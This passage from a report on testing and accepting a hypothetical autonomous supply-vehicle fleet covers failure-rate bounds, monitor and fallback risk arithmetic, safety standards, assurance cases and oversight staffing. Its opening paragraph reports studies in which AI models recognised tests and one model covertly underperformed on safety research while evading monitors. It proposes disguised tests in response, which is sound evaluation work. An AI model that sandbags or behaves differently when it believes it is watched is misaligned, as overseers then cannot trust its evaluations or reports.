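An agent may behave differently if it recognises a test. *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (UK AI Security Institute, October 2026) reports that newer Claude models more often said they were being tested when the institute replayed a scenario. *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra did worse work on some safety research without disclosing it, and that OpenAI's monitors mostly missed this. Neither study measured stated confidence, but both give reasons not to rely on an agent's own account of how sure it is or how well it did its work.

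The fleet's team can mix test reports with ordinary ones, in the same format and at the usual times, while a separate program stops the resulting routes from reaching real vehicles. For the ordinary reports, the team can compare the agents' stated confidence with what the convoys and patrols later find on the road. If the agents are better calibrated in obvious tests than in disguised ones, the team should use the figures from the disguised tests.

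## Deciding whether the evidence is sufficient

After testing, someone has to decide whether the 50 vehicles may go into service. Suppose they completed every trial without a hazardous action, meaning one that could injure someone or wreck a vehicle. That record puts an upper limit on how often they take hazardous actions, but the limit may be higher than the team expects, and it applies only to conditions like those in the trials.

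### What a clean record proves

If a system fails in a share p of encounters, and the encounters are independent, the chance of getting through n of them without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the 95% upper bound on p, the team sets this chance to 5% and solves:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

Ten clean trials give a bound of 26%, and 100 give one of 3%. Getting the bound below 1% takes 299.

Medical researchers use the same rule for side effects. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide to summarising research on them, warns against treating "no events" as "safe" without asking how thoroughly the researchers looked, how many patients they studied and for how long. The fleet's team has a similar problem if its log records only collisions, because a vehicle that misses a boulder by ten centimetres then counts as a success.

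Demanding a perfect record also rejects many good systems. A vehicle with a true failure rate of 0.1%, ten times better than required, has a 26% chance of failing at least once in 299 trials. Allowing a few failures in a longer test is fairer:

| Failures allowed | Trials needed to show a rate below 1% | Chance that a vehicle with a true rate of 0.1% passes |
|---|---|---|
| **0** | 299 | 74% |
| **1** | 473 | 92% |
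| **2** | 628 | 97% |

The team has to choose a row before testing starts. If it plans 299 trials, sees a failure and then extends the test to 473, it gives the vehicle two chances to pass. If the team repairs the fault instead, the count goes back to zero, because the earlier trials tested a different system.

### Which conditions the bound covers

In the fleet's natural mix, 299 encounters include about six in unseen conditions. If all six are clean, the upper bound on the failure rate in those conditions is 39%. The vehicles could therefore fail in more than a third of encounters in unseen conditions and still plausibly produce the record taken to show an overall failure rate below 1%.

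The whole fleet would need 15 weeks to meet 299 obstacles in unseen conditions, so the team will probably stage most of them. But hand-picked cases support a different claim, that the vehicles can handle the kind of cases the testers picked. If the testers looked for the worst cases, a record with no failures is encouraging, but it can't be converted into a failure rate. If they used whichever storms were closest to the depot, the record may make the vehicles look more reliable than they are.

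The team can avoid this problem by picking cases at random within a condition and weighting the result by how often the condition occurs. Suppose the team draws 299 encounters at random from those in unseen conditions, and the vehicles handle every one. Failures in unseen conditions then add at most 0.02 × 0.01, or 0.0002, to the overall failure rate per encounter.

The trials also have to be independent. If the 299 encounters come from 12 storms, and each storm is either easy or hard for every vehicle in it, the team effectively has 12 trials and a bound of 22%.

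### Combining the results

Hazardous actions in unseen conditions are too rare to count directly in a short trial, so the team estimates their rate from the parts it has tested. A wrong result can cause a hazardous action if the monitor misses it and the planner acts on it. It can also do so if the monitor flags it but the fallback fails. The rate per encounter is

R = u × w × [m × h + (1 − m) × f]

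| Symbol | Meaning | Value |
|---|---|---|
| **u** | Share of encounters in unseen conditions | 0.02 |
| **w** | Share of those in which the classifier is wrong | 0.3 |
| **m** | Share of wrong results that the monitor misses | 0.1 |
| **h** | Chance that a missed wrong result leads to a hazardous action | 0.2 |
| **f** | Chance that the fallback fails dangerously after a flag | 0.05 |

The value of w is higher than the 25% error rate for results at 0.9 confidence in dust because it includes results with lower confidence. The value of h is well below 1 because many mistakes, such as classifying a bush as a rock, cause only a detour.

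Unflagged wrong results contribute 0.02 × 0.3 × 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.00012. Flagged wrong results followed by a failed fallback contribute 0.02 × 0.3 × 0.9 × 0.05 = 0.00027. The total is 0.00039 hazardous actions per encounter, or about 20 a year for a fleet that encounters 1,000 obstacles a week.

The doubtful number is m. The monitor flagged 18 of 20 unseen conditions, and the calculation assumes that it misses wrong results no more often than right ones. But a monitor that relies on the classifier's internal features may miss wrong results more often. If it misses half of them because both fail on the same images, missed results contribute 0.0006 and flagged ones 0.00015, for a total of 0.00075, nearly double the earlier total.

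Six of the 20 weekly encounters in unseen conditions produce wrong results. A monitor with a 10% miss rate would miss two of the 20. If both are among the six, it misses a third of the wrong results and the total is 0.0006. Missing half of them would take an overall miss rate of at least 15%, but 18 out of 20 is too small a sample to rule that out.

The team therefore has to measure the dependence, which takes little work compared with the rest of the testing. Among the 29 wrong "bush" results in dust, a monitor that misses 10% would miss about three, and one that misses half would miss 14 or 15. The team can distinguish these cases with data it already has, at least for dust, provided the 29 results come from several storms.

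The formula also shows which improvement is worth paying for:

| Change | Rate per encounter | Hazardous actions a year |
|---|---|---|
| **None** | 0.00039 | 20 |
| **Monitor misses 5% of wrong results instead of 10%** | 0.00035 | 18 |
| **Fallback fails 2.5% of the time instead of 5%** | 0.00026 | 13 |
| **Monitor misses half of wrong results** | 0.00075 | 39 |
| **Fallback fails 20% of the time in dust** | 0.0012 | 62 |

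Halving the fallback's failures helps more than halving the monitor's misses. In the last row, a flagged mistake is as dangerous as a missed one, so the monitor makes no difference.

The acceptance decision also needs to account for familiar conditions, which these figures exclude and where the classifier makes 98 mistakes a week. If just one in 100 of those mistakes led to a hazardous action, they would add about 51 hazardous actions a year, more than twice the total for unseen conditions.

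### Best estimates or upper bounds

Putting the 95% upper bound for each number into the formula may be less cautious than it seems. Winkler, Smith and Fryback warn in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* that such bounds can backfire in later calculations, and argue that it is "better to be candid than conservative".

Suppose the fleet's fallback has failed in 5% of thousands of trials, and a new one has had no failures in 40 trials. The upper bound on the new one's failure rate is 7%, so a team that compares bounds would keep the old one, although the new one is probably better. A Bayesian estimate starts from how plausible each failure rate seemed before the trials and updates that with the results. If every rate seemed equally plausible, the estimate for the new fallback is 2.4%. Another common starting point, also meant to be neutral, gives 1.2%. Because neutral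 starting points can give different estimates, Winkler and colleagues prefer to use whatever is already known, which here might be the record of similar fallbacks.

Multiplying bounds makes the problem worse. If the team takes separate bounds for w, m and f, and the errors are independent, all three true values exceed their bounds only once in 8,000 cases. The result is extremely pessimistic, by an unknown amount. A better method is to calculate with best estimates, then move one number at a time to the end of its plausible range and see whether the decision changes.

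### What safety standards demand

In the 2020 paper on brittleness, Lohn compared AI failure rates with the levels that safety standards set. These are approximate:

| Standard | Least demanding level with a limit | Most demanding level |
|---|---|---|
| **Aircraft software** | 1 failure in 1,000 hours | 1 in a billion hours |
| **Road vehicles** | 1 in a million hours | 1 in 100 million hours |
| **General industrial, continuous use** | 1 in 100,000 hours | 1 in 100 million hours |
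| **General industrial, occasional use** | 1 in 10 uses | 1 in 10,000 uses |

If each supply vehicle drives 40 hours a week, 0.39 hazardous actions a week is about one per 5,000 hours of driving. This meets the lowest aircraft level, which is for faults with minor consequences, but it is about 200 times too frequent for the lowest road vehicle level. The industrial per-use scale is a poor fit for this fleet because it is meant for functions that seldom have to act, such as an emergency shutdown, and these vehicles meet an obstacle every two hours of driving. A supplier might still be tempted to use that scale, because one hazardous action in 2,600 encounters would meet its second-highest level.

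Lohn mainly argued that AI fell short by orders of magnitude even on familiar data. The best image classifiers of 2020 were wrong more than 1% of the time on ImageNet. A system that processes ten images a second would need an accuracy of 0.99999997 to meet even the lowest aircraft level. Newer results are better on some tasks but don't close the gap. The large model that Li, Klein and colleagues tested in 2025 got 0.2% of undistorted pictures wrong, which at ten a second would be 72 errors an hour. The runway model that Dario and colleagues tested in 2026 made an error in 20.2% of undamaged pictures. The tasks differ too much for these results to measure progress precisely.

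The accuracy figure counts every image the model gets wrong as a system failure, which is too strict if the planner ignores isolated mistakes. Lohn also cautions that the levels aren't simply failure rates. The US military's system safety standard describes the failure probability of a single software function as "difficult at best" to determine, and the aircraft software standard rejects treating software errors like random hardware faults.

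The levels apply to whole functions, so a system can be more reliable than its parts. Road vehicle engineers may build a function of the highest level, D, from two components of level B if the components are independent. A classifier and a monitor are not independent if they fail on the same images. The required level also depends on whether a person can step in, so removing the driver can raise it even if the fault stays the same. For a fault that could kill, but only in situations that seldom arise, the road vehicle standard sets no level if a driver can easily control the result, and level B if nobody can.

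A fleet also loses some protection that human drivers provide. Lohn points out that people differ, which guards against everyone failing in the same way. Fifty copies of one classifier may well mistake the same boulder for a bush, which 50 human drivers are unlikely to do.

By the 3/n rule, this fleet would have to drive three million hours without a failure to show that it meets the lowest road vehicle level, which would take it 29 years. Any decision to accept a system at such a level must therefore rest on an argument as well as a test record.

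### An assurance case for the fleet

An assurance case sets that argument out in writing by stating a claim about the system, the evidence for it, and the reasoning that connects the two. In its guidebook on autonomous systems, the Department of Defense recommends breaking the main claim into smaller ones until test results or analysis can support each directly. It also recommends listing and answering "defeaters", which are possibilities that would undermine a claim if true.

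Suppose the supply team decided before testing that unseen conditions may cause at most 0.0005 hazardous actions per encounter. A short case, as invented as the fleet itself, might read:

The claim is that an unseen condition causes the fleet to take a hazardous action in at most 5 of every 10,000 encounters on its surveyed routes.

| Supporting claim | Evidence | Possible defeater |
|---|---|---|
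| Unseen conditions make up about 2% of encounters | Twelve weeks of field recordings | The weeks were all in one season |
| The classifier is wrong in about 30% of them | Labelled images from storms kept out of training | The storms were all at one site |
| The monitor flags most wrong results | It flagged 26 of 29 in dust | All 29 were "bush" results |
| The fallback handles 95% of flagged wrong results | Forced switches on a dusty track | The operators knew a test was coming |

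A wrong result becomes dangerous only if the monitor misses it or the fallback fails. With the measured values, a dangerous wrong result occurs in 0.039% of encounters.

The approval allows vehicles to enter dust only in daylight, with no more than six vehicles in any one storm. It covers the tested classifier, camera and settings, and expires after six months.

The limit of six comes from the fallback tests, in which three operators could answer only six vehicles within five minutes. The case also needs its limits because the monitor missed three of 29 wrong results, which is compatible with a true miss rate of up to 25%. That rate would put the total at 0.00053, just over what the team allows. If the limits halve the share of unseen conditions to 1%, the total is at most about 0.00026, and even if the monitor misses half of the wrong results, it is about 0.00038.

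A reviewer could still challenge the connecting argument by finding another way the system could cause harm. For example, the monitor may raise a false alarm when the classifier is right, stopping the vehicle on a blind bend, and the table contains no evidence about that. Someone outside the project should look for such gaps, because people who want a system approved tend to find the defeaters they can answer.

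The Department of Defense acknowledges that assurance cases take time, become hard to manage for complex systems, and give no easy way to calculate overall confidence. A case this short leaves out a lot, but a buyer can read it in two minutes and see which claim is weakest.

### Accept, limit, add a fallback or reject

The team has four options. The yearly figures cover unseen conditions only, and run from a monitor that misses 10% of wrong results to one that misses half:

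| Option | Hazardous actions a year | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| **Accept without limits** | 20 to 39 | None at first |
| **Accept with the limits above** | 10 to 20 | Late deliveries in storms and at night |
| **Add a radar that stops the vehicle for solid objects** | 4 to 8, if it prevents 80% | New hardware and another round of tests |
| **Reject** | None from these vehicles | People have to drive the trucks |

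The 80% figure for the radar also assumes independence. Radar works well in dust, but a person reflects its signal much more weakly than a truck does, so the team would have to measure which hazardous actions it prevents. Rejection also carries risk, since the drivers would then be in the storm themselves.

Industries tend to choose different options. Lohn describes how drug companies develop many candidates and discard most of them, while developers of driverless cars put a limited number on the road in confined areas and watch how they perform. The second approach suits the supply fleet fairly well, though it would suit a nuclear power station badly because a single failure could do enormous harm over a wide area. On these figures, the team should accept the vehicles with limits and test the radar in the meantime, because 29 results can't establish the miss rate needed to justify accepting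 them without limits.

### What the test report must disclose

A limit on a system's use only protects people who know about it. GAO's April 2026 review of 13 federal AI purchases covered a model that FEMA, the US disaster agency, used to find damaged buildings in aerial images. FEMA officials found that the model did not reliably distinguish types of dwelling, and they expected it to be less accurate in regions unlike those in its training images. They documented neither point, so colleagues using the same contract elsewhere in the country might never have learned of the problem. FEMA kept the vendor for another 12 months and has since retired the system.

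For the supply vehicles, the report should contain:

- the version of every component, with its thresholds
- the number of trials in each condition, and the number of separate storms or sites they came from
- how the testers chose the cases, and which were simulated
- every failure, including those the developers have since repaired
- how often the classifier, monitor and fallback failed together
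- the conditions that nobody tested
- the limit on use and the date on which the approval ends

The report should include repaired failures because they show what kinds of mistake the developers tend to make. An operator in a new region probably needs the list of untested conditions more than any other part, though it is also likely to be the part a supplier least wants to write.

The buyer also has to know which parts of a system use AI. CNAS's *Safe and Effective* (2025) recommends contracts that require developers to disclose any parts that use hard-to-assure AI techniques, so that testers don't overlook "hidden AI". Outsiders now have less opportunity to learn from military test results, because the Pentagon ended its public weapons testing reports in August 2026, according to Terrill's *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* (2026).

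### When to test again

The evidence describes one system in one setting, and either can change:

| Trigger | What may no longer hold | What to repeat |
|---|---|---|
| **New classifier version** | Error rate, calibration and the monitor's detection rate | Tests of all three, then fault injection with a new error model |
| **New camera** | The same, because every image changes | The same |
| **Drift in inputs, such as a new region or season** | The 2% share of unseen conditions | The count of conditions, and tests in any new ones |
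| **Rise or sharp fall in alarms** | Unclear until someone looks at the images | Inspection, then tests of whatever changed |
| **Fewer operators or more vehicles** | The limit of six vehicles per storm | The surge test |

Drift can raise the risk without any change to the vehicles. If the fleet moves to a dustier region and unseen conditions rise from 2% to 6% of encounters, the rate of hazardous actions triples to 0.0012. Weekly alarms would rise from 67 to about 101, so the team could set a trigger at 90. If alarms were independent, chance would set it off about once in four or five years. But storms bring many alarms at once, so a separate count for dry weeks would be more sensitive to drift. A sharp fall in alarms also matters, because the monitor may have stopped working.

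Systems with memory, such as the route-planning agents, need a retest date too, since they can change without a new version.

Not every software change requires a full retest. The Department of Defense recommends code isolation, keeping safety-critical software separate from the rest so that changes elsewhere need only limited tests. If the delivery schedule can't affect the brakes, a new schedule screen doesn't need to be tested in a dust storm. The separation costs more at the start and requires a modular design. It also can't be applied within a neural network, because retraining the network to recognise goats may change how it classifies boulders.

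Buyers should settle all this before they sign a contract. Another FEMA team in GAO's review used an existing contract to save time and then could not require its vendor to run tests after the award. In *Measuring and Influencing Trustworthiness of AI Enabled Systems*, Pomales and Charnetzki (2025) give testers a checklist for confirming that the requirements cover operation outside the model's safe bounds, monitoring that shows when to retrain, and a procedure for swapping the model. If there is no swap procedure, they advise asking for a demonstration during live testing.

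Like the Pentagon's manual, White House guidance, as GAO summarises it, tells agencies to test with data that vendors can't access. The data should also be as close as possible to what the system handles in use, which for this fleet would again include few unseen conditions.

### Whether anyone has the staff and tools

The Pentagon's Office of the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E), which independently oversees how the military services test new systems, shrank in 2025. According to GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026), its authorised civilian positions fell from 89 in May 2025 to 30 in June, then recovered to 45 by January 2026, about half the original number. The number of programs on its oversight list fell by about a third, from 265 in fiscal year 2024 to 173 in 2025.

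Staff told GAO that they had taken on more programs, or programs outside their expertise, and that this raised the risk of weapons reaching troops with undocumented shortfalls. A halted support contract also disrupted their access to test data for about two months. Fast-track programs get the least scrutiny. Military Times' *Pentagon’s push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026) reported that the office oversaw 15 of roughly 110 such programs in February 2026, although the office had received $10.6 million in fiscal 2024 to expand that work.

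The services still run the tests themselves, but these cuts make it less likely that someone outside a program will notice that its test plan omits dusty conditions.

DOT&E wrote in its report for fiscal 2025 that quantifying the performance and risk of AI-enabled systems requires expertise in software integration and data analytics. It planned to study which skills the recent cuts had left short. Oliverio (2026) reports in *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* that the Pentagon office overseeing responsible use of AI had filled three of its 10 authorised positions by February 2026. Officials told GAO that the department counted 378 uses of AI that month. The services and agencies carry out the policy, so the office doesn't have to review every use itself, but they rely on central guidance. The Pentagon also hadn't finished working out who belongs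 to its AI workforce, and a GAO recommendation to set a timeline for doing so was still open in September 2025.

Civilian agencies have similar gaps. Officials at all five agencies in GAO's April review had trouble getting access to technical experts and choosing methods for testing AI. Staff at NIST, the US standards institute, said that well-defined, universal AI tests don't exist yet. None of the four agencies whose policies GAO checked required officials to record what they had learned from buying AI, so the next buyer may have to rediscover the same problems. Some programs have found their own methods. Officials on Maven, a military image analysis program, gave small contracts to several vendors and tested their products before awarding larger contracts.

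Policy and tools are also behind. In December 2025, GAO called for Pentagon rules that would bring testers into acquisition planning and require iterative testing, including with digital twins (virtual copies of a system). The department fully agreed with seven of the 13 recommendations. CNAS wants the Pentagon to give testers and contractors shared, validated simulation tools so that each program doesn't build its own, and DOT&E has asked for investment in a credible synthetic test range for autonomous systems. Pomales and Charnetzki designed their checklist partly for testers who are new to AI, but in September 2025 they were still looking for partners to try it.
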